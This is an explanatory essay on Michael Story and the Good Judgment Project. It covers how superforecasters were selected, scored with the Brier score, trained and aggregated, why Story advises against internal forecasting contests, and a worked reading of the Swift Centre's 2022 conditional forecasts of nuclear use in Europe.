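# Michael Story on how superforecasters work and what makes forecasts reliable

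## Michael Story and the Good Judgment Project

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting numerical probabilities on future events whose outcomes can later be checked, such as an election result, a missile test or the spread of a disease. Forecasters may use statistics, but they use judgment to settle on the final number. Much of what researchers know about doing this well comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015, in which participants assigned probabilities to the same questions and were ranked by accuracy. The team found that some of its volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest across many subjects, and it called the top 2% or so "superforecasters".

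Michael Story was one of those volunteers. In about 2011, while he was at university, he received an email in which Tetlock asked for people to make forecasts "of importance to national security". He joined, qualified as a superforecaster and later became a managing director of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. Its website gives him both titles. A copy of the company's team page on Longterm Wiki lists Tetlock and Mellers as co-founders and says the company provides forecasting and training to public and private organisations. In 2022 Story founded the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* describes as a nonprofit that publishes forecasts from expert forecasters and finance professionals.

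Story sets out his views on forecasting mainly in three texts. In Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters*, an interview of 25 November 2015, he explains the project to outsiders. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* advises most organisations against running such contests among their own staff. Story's essay dates from late 2022, probably December, since Sempere (2023) lists it among the period's new writing in *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*. In *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, an interview from December 2023, de Neufville asks him why accurate forecasts so seldom change anyone's decisions. All three texts predate a large change in the field. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judges that AI forecasting agents are now close to human performance, a year after writing that they could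 not compete with the best people.

Story sells forecasts, and the advice in his essay favours the kind of product that the Swift Centre offers. He acknowledges this by describing the centre's work under the heading "Talking my own book", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns. De Neufville also forecasts for the centre, and tells his readers so. Story's commercial interest matters more for his remarks on what organisations want from forecasters than for his claims about the tournament. The remarks rest largely on his own dealings with organisations, while anyone can compare the claims with the papers that came out of the tournament.

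### Tetlock's study of pundits

The project grew out of something Tetlock noticed in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, analysts with excellent credentials disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next, so it was hard to see what their expertise amounted to. Ordinary commentary couldn't settle the matter, because events can't contradict a pundit who writes that a regime "may well" fall. Tetlock (2014) remarks in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the real world offers plenty of rhetorical cover for forecasting failures. To test the experts, he had to make them commit in advance to answers he could score.

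Story told Quillette that Tetlock recruited 284 pundits and had them make 82,000 predictions between 1983 and 2003. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Story said a typical question was whether the economy would grow faster, stay on trend or go into recession. Random guesses among three answers would be right about a third of the time, and Story repeated the famous verdict that the pundits on average did no better than dart-throwing monkeys. Those who got the most attention from the media and governments did worst. Story partly blamed incentives, because producers wanted bold and precise scenarios.

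Some pundits did beat the average, and Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* records that Tetlock's view was always more nuanced than the book's sceptical reception, because the original sample included some exceptional people. In a passage from his later book *Superforecasting*, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock also writes that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out. The monkey comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well experts forecast events less than a year away.

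Story attributes the problem only partly to poor incentives. He also cites a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked political scientists one of two questions about the following year. Some were asked how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others were asked only how likely a suspension was, for any reason. By Story's figures, the average answer was 4% to the first question and 1% to the second. Both averages cannot be right, because any future with an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension, so the two together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding an invasion makes the scenario less likely, but it feels more likely because the break in relations is easier to picture.

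Story credits Tetlock with drawing three remedies from the pundit study: reward accuracy, help people catch their biases, and keep track records so that better forecasters are given more weight. The remedies fit the failures found in the study well, but Tetlock had only observed the experts and had not tested any of the remedies, so they were still hypotheses.

### The tournament from a participant's side

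The US government provided the chance to test them. Story recounts that its intelligence agencies were criticised for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again for reporting weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. A reorganisation of the services led to the creation in 2006 of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research with a high risk of failure and a large potential benefit. IARPA set up the tournament, in which five university research groups competed, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that each group built its own platform and ran its own contest on the same questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months.

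The research groups competed with one another, and *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) explains that each had to submit a new probability on its questions every day. Inside the Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers, including Story, also competed with one another, and the researchers used their forecasts to compute the team's official probability.

Story remembers volunteers answering about 100 questions a year, on matters such as Russian troop movements, North Korean missile tests and the spread of diseases. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events over two years. That is roughly 100 forecasts per person per year, which is consistent with Story's figure. Participants could revise a forecast until the question's closing date, according to Pharmacy Times'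 *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. This revising, which forecasters call updating, was a large part of the work, since a question could stay open for months while the news changed.

The questions had to be narrow enough for an umpire to settle. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the example of a question about whether the French or Swiss medical teams investigating the death of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find evidence of polonium, a radioactive poison, in his remains. Some forecasters with strong views took this to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. But the question asked only about a laboratory finding, and polonium could have reached the body in several ways. The best superforecasters considered these and put the probability on the higher side of "maybe". The investigators did find evidence of polonium.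 Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question came out, keep arguments about larger matters out of the scoring, but they also require forecasters to answer the question as written.

The volunteers received $250 in Amazon vouchers for a year of forecasting, or about $2.50 a question. According to AI Impacts, the payment did not depend on accuracy, or on effort beyond a minimum. Tetlock says the project could not pay for accuracy, so it paid superforecasters and idlers alike. The first of the three remedies therefore took an unusual form for the volunteers, who competed for reputation and status through their scores.

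The project's design used the other two remedies more directly. The researchers gave some volunteers about an hour of training on probability and common biases, and ran a randomised trial to see whether it helped. They also organised some volunteers into teams and experimented with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price can serve as a probability. To use track records, they picked the most accurate 2% each year and, as AI Impacts describes, put them together in teams the next year. The project used these methods to beat IARPA's fourth-year target in its first year.

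The volunteers who answered the email were not typical of the public, though Story recalls only two entry requirements, an undergraduate degree and a willingness to try. According to AI Impacts, 83% were male, 74% were US citizens and their average age was forty. The 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues reports that participants scored higher than the general population on intelligence and political knowledge, so the superforecasters were the top 2% of a group that was already well above average.

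### The Brier score

Scoring a probability is less obvious than scoring a yes or a no. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the forecast was not exactly wrong, because the forecaster had allowed for that outcome one time in five. The tournament used the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It measures the gap between the stated probability and what happened, and squares it. Write *p* for the probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

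Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no". The 80% forecast implies a 20% chance that the event will not happen, which is also off by 0.2, so the total is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. On a yes-or-no question, the original score is always double the simpler one and ranges from 0 to 2. Unlike the simpler version, the original also works for questions with three or more answers.

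Published figures use both scales. The tournament used the original version, according to AI Impacts, while Life Itself explains the score with the simpler one, on which a 60% forecast of rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it does not. Readers therefore need to know which scale a score of 0.25 is on. Always forecasting 50% would produce that score on the simpler scale, but on the original scale 0.25 is much better than always forecasting 50%. Percentage comparisons are safer because, on yes-or-no questions, a group whose score is 30% lower than another's on one scale is also 30% lower on the other.

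Tetlock describes the Brier score as a rule designed to make people report their true probabilities. It does this by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% to look decisive gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. More generally, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score on average.

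Careers do not always work this way. When Tetlock explained the rule to an audience in 2015, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody consults. Kahneman agreed that someone who believes 95% might do best to say 100%. Tetlock replied that each organisation has to decide how heavily to punish overconfidence. Like pundits, forecasters outside a tournament may have good reason to state a number they do not believe.

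### Accuracy and calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, those given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. Calibration differs from accuracy, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be of almost no use.

Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on five of them. Anna says 50% every day. Ben says 80% on five days, and it rains on four of them. He says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. Carla says 70% on every rainy day and 30% on every dry day.

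| Forecaster | Well calibrated? | Brier score (0 to 1) | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Carla | No | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Anna's calibration is perfect, since it rained on half of her 50% days, but her forecasts cannot help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben is just as well calibrated and more accurate, because he can tell likely days from unlikely ones, which forecasters call discrimination. Carla has the best score of the three, although her calibration is poor. It rained every time she said 70% and never when she said 30%, so she separated wet days from dry ones perfectly but was too cautious in her probabilities. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a good score alone does not show which of them a forecaster has.

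The score also depends on the questions. A forecaster who answers only easy ones will look better than a colleague who takes on hard ones, so comparisons are fair only when people answer the same questions over the same period. The tournament came close to this for thousands of people, which made it a good way to find out who could forecast. Story insists in his essay that this was its real purpose. He calls the project "a study of people" and writes that he has not heard anyone cite its years of predictions except as anecdotes about the forecasters who made them.

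## Choosing forecasters and producing a probability

In his 2023 interview with de Neufville, Story summarised what forecasters know about answering a given set of questions accurately. The method is to select people with the right psychology, train and support them, put them in teams, and combine their probabilities using either an algorithm that favours recent forecasts or a market. It comes more from the Good Judgment Project's findings than from Story himself, who adds a strong claim about whom to choose and a rule of thumb about Russia. He says little about how a forecaster arrives at a first probability, so the advice on that step comes from Tetlock and other researchers.

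### Track records and expertise

Story told Quillette in 2015 that nearly all intelligence organisations recruit by regional expertise and treat knowledge of a subject as a sign that someone can predict it. He thinks a track record is a better sign and that an amateur with a good one will generally beat an expert who has none. By his figures, teams of superforecasters beat the algorithms of rival research groups by 35–60% and open prediction markets by 20–35%. According to "unconfirmed leaks", they also beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%.

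Other sources broadly support the first two figures. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment Inc., put the project's lead over the other research groups at 35–72%, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Price Wise Forecasting* repeats Story's range for prediction markets. But the lead over the other groups includes the benefits of teamwork and of combining many forecasts, so it cannot show how much came from choosing the right people.

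Persistence from year to year is better evidence on that point. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of the top 2% kept their status the following year, whereas only about 2% would have done so if they had merely been lucky. By then the project had put them in elite teams, which may have helped them stay ahead. Across all forecasters, most of whom got no such help, one year's accuracy correlated at 0.65 with the next year's, which is high for volunteers whose free time varied.

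Part of what persisted in superforecasters was effort. Mellers and colleagues found in their 2014 paper that superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. A good record is therefore a sign of sustained work on a question as well as talent. Tetlock says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that it helps to treat one's beliefs as hypotheses and to be at least one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, the ability to find patterns in unfamiliar problems.

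None of this shows that amateurs beat experts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, found surprisingly few studies comparing the two when they wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Leech also reexamined Tetlock's study of pundits, which people often cite as proof that well-read amateurs match specialists. He found that the "dilettantes" in its main comparison were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

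In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), Leech and Yagudin report finding only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had all chosen to take part in forecasting, so the gap might be wider for experts in general.

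Story's claim is more convincing as advice on hiring, since it concerns experts without a record, and an employer can't tell whether such an expert is excellent or hopeless. Leech and Yagudin similarly argue that good forecasters may be easier to identify than good experts, because forecasters' scores are public, even where the best expert would beat the average forecaster. The practical choice is then between the best forecaster and an average expert.

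In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls it dangerous to ignore experts completely. He thinks they are good at generating interesting questions, though he is less sure about their answers. Experts can also explain how something works, which you can't learn from a probability. For example, an engineer designing a building to survive earthquakes needs a geologist, even if the geologist has a poor Brier score.

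### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Story was right to call his 30% figure unconfirmed, because nobody has published the data behind it. David Ignatius reported a similar finding in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, attributing it to a participant in the project. He wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data.

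The study people usually cite in support came later, from the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with prices from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where the analysts had traded. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's method scored 0.15 and the market 0.23 (lower is better), a lead of 34.7% for the project.

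Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that the winning method drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Unlike the analysts' market, the method also gave more weight to people with good records and made the combined probability more extreme.

Goldstein's data allow a fairer comparison, because the project also ran a prediction market. Leech and Yagudin put its advantage over the analysts' market at about 10%, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. If the project's market scored 10% better than the analysts' 0.23, it scored about 0.21, so most of the gap between 0.23 and the winning method's 0.15 is between two sets of forecasts from the project's own volunteers. Better aggregation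 probably explains much of that difference, and might have helped the analysts too, but we can't tell how much because the winning method also included superforecasters.

The analysts were also an imperfect sample of expertise. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that they were a small, self-selected part of the workforce, and perhaps better at forecasting than their colleagues. But a commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review noted that some might have been trading outside their specialty, such as a Horn of Africa specialist trading on the price of the rouble. The comparison supports the project's methods as a package, but it is poor evidence that talented amateurs know more than analysts with access to classified information.

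### Starting from a base rate

Tetlock recommends that forecasters start with the base rate, meaning how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust it cautiously for the details of the current case. Forecasters call the first step the outside view and the second the inside view.

Suppose a question asks whether a government will fall within a year, and similar governments have fallen in 10% of past years. Large protests then break out. The forecaster judges that such protests are three times as likely in a year when the government falls as in a year when it survives. In 100 such years, the government would fall in 10 and survive in 90. If protests occur in 6 of the 10 years with a fall (60%) and 18 of the 90 years without one (20%), the government falls in 6 of the 24 years with protests, so the new probability is 25%.

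The calculation is quicker in odds, the chance that something happens against the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. Here, multiplying the old odds of 1 to 9 by a ratio of 3 gives new odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however dramatic it looks.

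A forecaster can do this arithmetic perfectly and still go wrong by choosing a poor comparison class. With invented base rates, the same protests could lead to very different answers:

| Comparison class | Base rate | After the protests |
|---|---|---|
| This country's own past governments | 2% | 6% |
| Similar governments elsewhere | 10% | 25% |
| Governments without a majority | 30% | 56% |

There is no formula for choosing the right row. According to AI Impacts, superforecasters often combine several classes, and a simple average of these three answers would be 29%. A class can also already include the evidence. If the forecaster had looked up governments *facing large protests*, the base rate would have been 25%, and tripling the odds for the protests would count them twice and give 50%.

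The research supports the habit of using comparison classes. The project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. AI Impacts reports an average Brier score of 0.17 for forecasts tagged "comparison classes" and 0.26 for the next-best tag. Some of that gap may exist because questions with an obvious comparison class are probably easier to answer.

Forecasters can also start from a good base rate and still score badly. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered it as time ran out. That was sensible because, if the risk is constant, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% with two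 months to go and 4% with three weeks to go. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44, on the scale where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone did slightly better at 1.31. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so one such result is weak evidence about the method.

Failing to update was a more common problem. When volunteers declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right in only about 70% of cases, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. People can also react too much. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not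 signalled a stop, and they were right. Good Judgment sells forecasts and chose this example itself, but it fits Tetlock's view that good forecasters must guard against both underreacting and overreacting.

### Correcting a known bias: Story and Russia

Story's own technique is to adjust other forecasters' estimates. When they estimated the chance that Russia would do something assertive or aggressive, he told de Neufville, "I would just up that by 10%". He thought their analysis was generally good, except that it left out Russia's willingness to take a more aggressive posture. If colleagues are reliably off in one direction, correcting their estimates takes much less time than researching every question from scratch.

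The rule is ambiguous, because adding 10% to a forecast of 40% could mean raising it by a tenth, to 44%, or by ten percentage points, to 50%. Story does not say which he meant. The difference is greatest for unlikely events, where a forecast of 5% becomes either 5.5% or 15%. Multiplying the odds by a fixed amount avoids both extremes. A factor of 1.5 turns 40% into 50%, but raises 5% to only about 7%.

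Whichever version he used, the benefit on any one question was small. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, if colleagues say 40% for events that happen half the time, moving to 50% improves the expected score from 0.26 to 0.25, and moving to 44% captures about two-thirds of that gain. If the colleagues' 40% was right, moving to 50% worsens the expected score by the same 0.01. The habit helps only when the bias is real, and a forecaster can check by scoring both the original and the adjusted numbers over many questions. Story says the habit "worked out pretty well" but gives no scores.

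He also thinks the "alpha", a trader's word for an advantage over the market, has gone. Everybody now sees Russia as more assertive than they did, so colleagues' forecasts already include the correction, and adding it again would overshoot. That change may have come late. Leech and Yagudin note that on 18 February 2022, days before the battle for Kyiv began, users of the public forecasting platform Metaculus gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. Story's rule would have raised the forecast to 16.5% or 25%, which is better but still low. Analysts with secret information do sometimes know more, and US intelligence had been warning of an invasion since early December.

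### Training and teams

Unusually good evidence supports Story's advice to train forecasters and put them in teams, because the project's researchers tested both in randomised experiments. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Some received no training, some learned to think through scenarios, and some learned about probability, including base rates and common biases. Within each of these three conditions, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25 that shared information online.

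Both interventions helped, and probability training beat scenario training. In the second year the researchers kept the most effective versions and put the 60 best performers into five elite teams. These are the average Brier scores from that year, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
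| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8% in each period. That is close to the overall range of 6–11% that AI Impacts cites, and a good result for less than an hour of training. Training probably works best on questions like those in the lesson, since Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that practice at calibration in one field transfers only modestly to others. Working in teams lowered scores more, especially late in the time a question was open, when untrained team members scored 38% lower than untrained people working alone. The superforecasters did best throughout, but the researchers had picked them for their records, so their row combines the effects of selection and teamwork.

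In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (2018), Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of teamwork. They analysed data from 982 participants, again with random assignment, and also compared people just above and just below a cut-off. They concluded that teamwork itself improved accuracy, and that more cooperative teams did better than less cooperative ones.

There are still reasons to doubt how much a team adds. Horowitz and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which groups were usually more prone to biases of judgment than individuals, because members can reinforce a mistake they share. People who work separately make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in an average. The fairest test therefore compares a team with the combined forecast of people working alone. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as putting the advantage of teams at 23% over individuals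 but only about 10% over the crowd's combined forecast. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* likewise concludes only that teaming "somewhat improved accuracy".

Whether a team is worth having may depend on how its members talk to one another. Tetlock observes that most conversations serve to save face, and that people let weak claims pass to be polite. Members of the best teams could disagree without making each other defensive. A superforecaster told AI Impacts that their forums now commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against the apparent consensus.

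### Combining the forecasts

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. The project improved on this by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Suppose Dana, who has an excellent record, said 80% yesterday, Eli said 60% last week, and Farah, whose record is poor, said 30% two months ago. The plain average is about 57%. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 raise it to 65%. Recency matters because the author of an old forecast may have stopped following the news.

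The project's algorithm then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, a step forecasters call extremizing. To explain why, Tetlock uses the example of a president whose advisers each say there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they have all read the same report, the probability is about 70%. If one relies on satellite images, another on an informant and another on intercepted messages, each has evidence the others lack, and the probability should be higher than 70%.

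A common formula for the adjustment, where *p* is the combined probability and *a* sets the strength, is:

extremized probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *p* = 0.70 and *a* = 2, this gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Tetlock says the project's statisticians turned 0.7 into roughly 0.85. Setting *a* to 1 leaves the probability unchanged, while setting it to 2 squares the odds, which is right for two people who both started at 50% and reached 70% on completely separate evidence. Five such people would justify about 99%, so an exponent of 2 for five advisers allows for much of their evidence overlapping.

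The adjustment misleads when forecasters share their evidence, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Moving from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time. The formula also treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which conflicts with the advice to begin from a base rate. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 10% and, on separate evidence, each rise to 30%. Their combined evidence supports about 62%, but with *a* = 2 the formula lowers their average from 30% to 16%.

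Tetlock says extremizing was very good for winning the tournament but "did occasionally crash and burn". As a deadline approached, forecasts that an event would happen drifted towards zero, sometimes too fast, and then the event happened at the last minute. An expert AI Impacts interviewed said more recent data made the algorithm's success look like a fluke. On this view, extremizing should usually produce small gains and occasionally large losses, and a tournament may happen to contain few of the losses.

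The adjustment also does less for the best forecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that aggregation algorithms have generally not improved superforecasters' accuracy significantly. One likely reason is that people who discuss their evidence have already included much of it in their own numbers. The statisticians could tune their adjustment because they had many forecasts from many people, with known outcomes. A small team without that history has no reliable way to choose *a*, and is safer with an average weighted by track record and recency.

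## Choosing questions that help someone decide

All of these methods start from a list of questions, but Story told de Neufville that decision-makers seldom have one. More often they have a vague worry about a country, and a forecaster could help them most by warning them about something they hadn't considered. Story thinks that forecasters had to work out the basics of accuracy first, but that they now know far more about answering questions than about finding ones that matter.

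Story wrote on Twitter in January 2022 that, after years of forecasting and more than 1,000 answered questions, it was "surprisingly hard to find an example" of a forecast that had changed someone's course and brought them a real benefit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecast can also help by confirming a plan or tipping a close decision, and organisations rarely publicise either. But Story's time at Good Judgment Inc. left him well placed to hear of successes.

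### The case against internal contests

Organisations that admire the Good Judgment Project often want to run their own tournament or prediction market. Story nearly always advises against it, even when the leaders are keen. One reason is that contests favour the wrong questions. Players want a fair game, so each question needs a clear event, a deadline and resolution criteria that nobody can dispute. But the organisation wants to know something much broader.

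In Story's North Korea example, a government might begin with "How worried should we be about North Korea?", which no umpire could settle. To make it scorable, the question writer has to pick one worry, say the missile programme, and drop others, such as an invasion of the South or the collapse of the regime. The writer then needs a threshold, a date and an event that outsiders can observe. Story's version is whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental ballistic missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024.

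On 31 October 2024 North Korea did launch an intercontinental missile. It went almost straight up, to a height of more than 7,000 km, and came down about 620 miles away. The answer to Story's question was still no, because the launch came a day late and the missile didn't travel far enough. A forecaster who had said 2% would have earned an almost perfect Brier score, but a client who took the 2% as a measure of the threat would have been badly misled. Better wording wouldn't tell the client what to do about North Korea either.

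A system that only answers questions also can't give the first warning of a danger, because somebody has to suspect the danger before they can write a question about it. A contest does produce a lot of information about the players, but that is of little use to a firm deciding where to build a factory.

Contests are also expensive. An organisation needs software, prizes or money to support the trading, a manager to keep people interested, and a lot of staff time to write and check questions. Story puts the cost at six figures or more. Few employees want to take part, and he notes that the same enthusiasts turn up on all the public forecasting sites, so the pool is smaller than it looks. A firm with 100,000 staff can get by with its hundred keenest forecasters, but a small firm may have almost nobody who is interested.

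Anyone can open a prediction market, but Story says in the interview with de Neufville that the information isn't free, because traders need some reason to take part. Prediction markets are legal in the UK, yet those on unusual subjects attract very little money on Betfair Exchange, one of the country's biggest gambling sites. This suggests that the law, which Americans often blame, isn't the only reason useful markets are scarce. Inside companies, Story says, staff will trade for fun but ignore a market on whether a merger will go through. The large American platforms have grown enormously since that interview, so it is no longer right to say that demand is low overall. But much of their trading is on sport, which fits his view that people come to be entertained.

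Story accepts forecasting contests for finding talent and for situations where people have strong reasons to mislead or are too emotional to judge well. In a disease outbreak, for example, institutions protect themselves and politics limits what people will say, so penalizing wrong forecasts is worthwhile even if the questions are slightly off target. On finding talent, he compares tournaments to medieval jousting, which identified good fighters without being a model of how to fight. He recalls that his superforecaster friends were early to understand masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines during the pandemic, but mostly shared these views on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings. These are anecdotes, and he doesn't say how often the same friends raised false alarms.

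### Why companies abandoned their markets

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a review they wrote in October 2021 for Upstart, an AI lending company. They advised against an internal market except in limited contexts or for macroeconomic questions. They list more than 25 well-known organisations that have used prediction markets, most of them only briefly.

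Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have been the problem with company prediction markets. At Siemens, traders predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the company's planning tools suggested it could be met. A market at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the firm's own methods did. These cases count against Story's claim that staff ignore markets on things the company cares about, since companies care about deadlines and sales. But both companies subsidised the trading, by giving people a starting stake or matching their deposits, which supports his point that somebody has to pay for it.

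Yagudin and colleagues are much more certain that markets fail to catch on than about why. They suspect the causes are clumsy software, the difficulty of writing informative questions, and the social disruption when a market exposes excuses. They also suggest that a company might make 20% better decisions without ever noticing. Hewlett-Packard's market apparently ended when the academic collaboration behind it did, and Google's stopped after its main advocates left, although Google later started another.

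Story gives less weight to office politics. He thinks it is self-serving for forecasters to blame bureaucracy and ignorance, and he argues that organisations that tried forecasting and then gave up can't have been culturally hostile to it. That doesn't follow, because a few enthusiasts can start a market in a firm where most managers dislike the idea. The Google case suggests how much can depend on those enthusiasts.

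### The Swift Centre's nuclear forecast

Story's alternative keeps the probabilities and track records but drops the contest. The Swift Centre takes one broad topic, and its panelists work out subquestions, put probabilities on them and explain their reasons in comments. Many of the subquestions call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens first, because these resemble the choices decision-makers face. Story told de Neufville that forecasters must "hug very close to decision makers" to learn what their options are.

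The Centre applied this method in October 2022, when Ukraine was retaking territory and Vladimir Putin had raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons, and UnHerd (2022) published the results. The main question was whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe as an act of hostility before 30 April 2023. The median answer was 9%, with individual answers from about 5% to 20%. Spread evenly over the period, 9% is about 1.3% for every 30 days. The panel then estimated the chance of several turning points before 1 April, and the chance of a detonation in the 30 days after each one.

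| Turning point | Chance it happens | Chance of a detonation in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine takes Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% |
| Ukraine takes Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% |
| Ukraine takes Chaplynka | 44% | 5.5% |
| Ukraine takes Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% |
| Russia loses Kherson and Zaporizhia regions | 31% | 3.2% |
| Russia loses Donetsk and Luhansk regions | 18% | 1.2% |
| Putin leaves office | 10.5% | 2% |

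A reader can compare the last column with 1.3% to see when to worry most. If Ukraine took Melitopol or Chaplynka, both in the south, the risk would be about four times the usual level. Panel members explained in written comments why the figure for Mariupol is so much lower. Its loss would probably mean that the Russian lines had collapsed, and most of the panel thought Russia would have used a nuclear weapon before then if it was going to use one.

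That explanation also shows how easily people can misread a conditional forecast. The 1.6% applies to a world in which Russia has already suffered a series of defeats without using a nuclear weapon, so it doesn't mean that attacking Mariupol would be safe. Likewise, an offensive that captured Chaplynka would probably have brought other Russian losses too, so the 5.5% doesn't mean that the capture by itself would quadruple the risk. An official deciding whether to support the offensive needs to know how much that decision would change the risk, which these figures don't directly measure.

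Multiplying the two columns gives the chance that both events happen. The chance that Ukraine would take Chaplynka and a detonation would follow within 30 days was 0.44 × 5.5%, or about 2.4%. That is roughly a quarter of the total 9%, so a government that watched only Chaplynka would miss most of the danger. Melitopol and Sievierodonetsk give similar products, but adding the three together would count some detonations more than once, because the same detonation could follow the capture of all three places.

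A single tournament question on the same risk is much less useful to a reader. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022) attracted 129 forecasters, whose final combined forecast was 7.71%. The question has careful resolution criteria, which exclude "dirty bombs", but it combines tests and attacks. A test and an attack on Ukraine would call for very different responses, and the 7.71% doesn't show how likely the forecasters thought each was.

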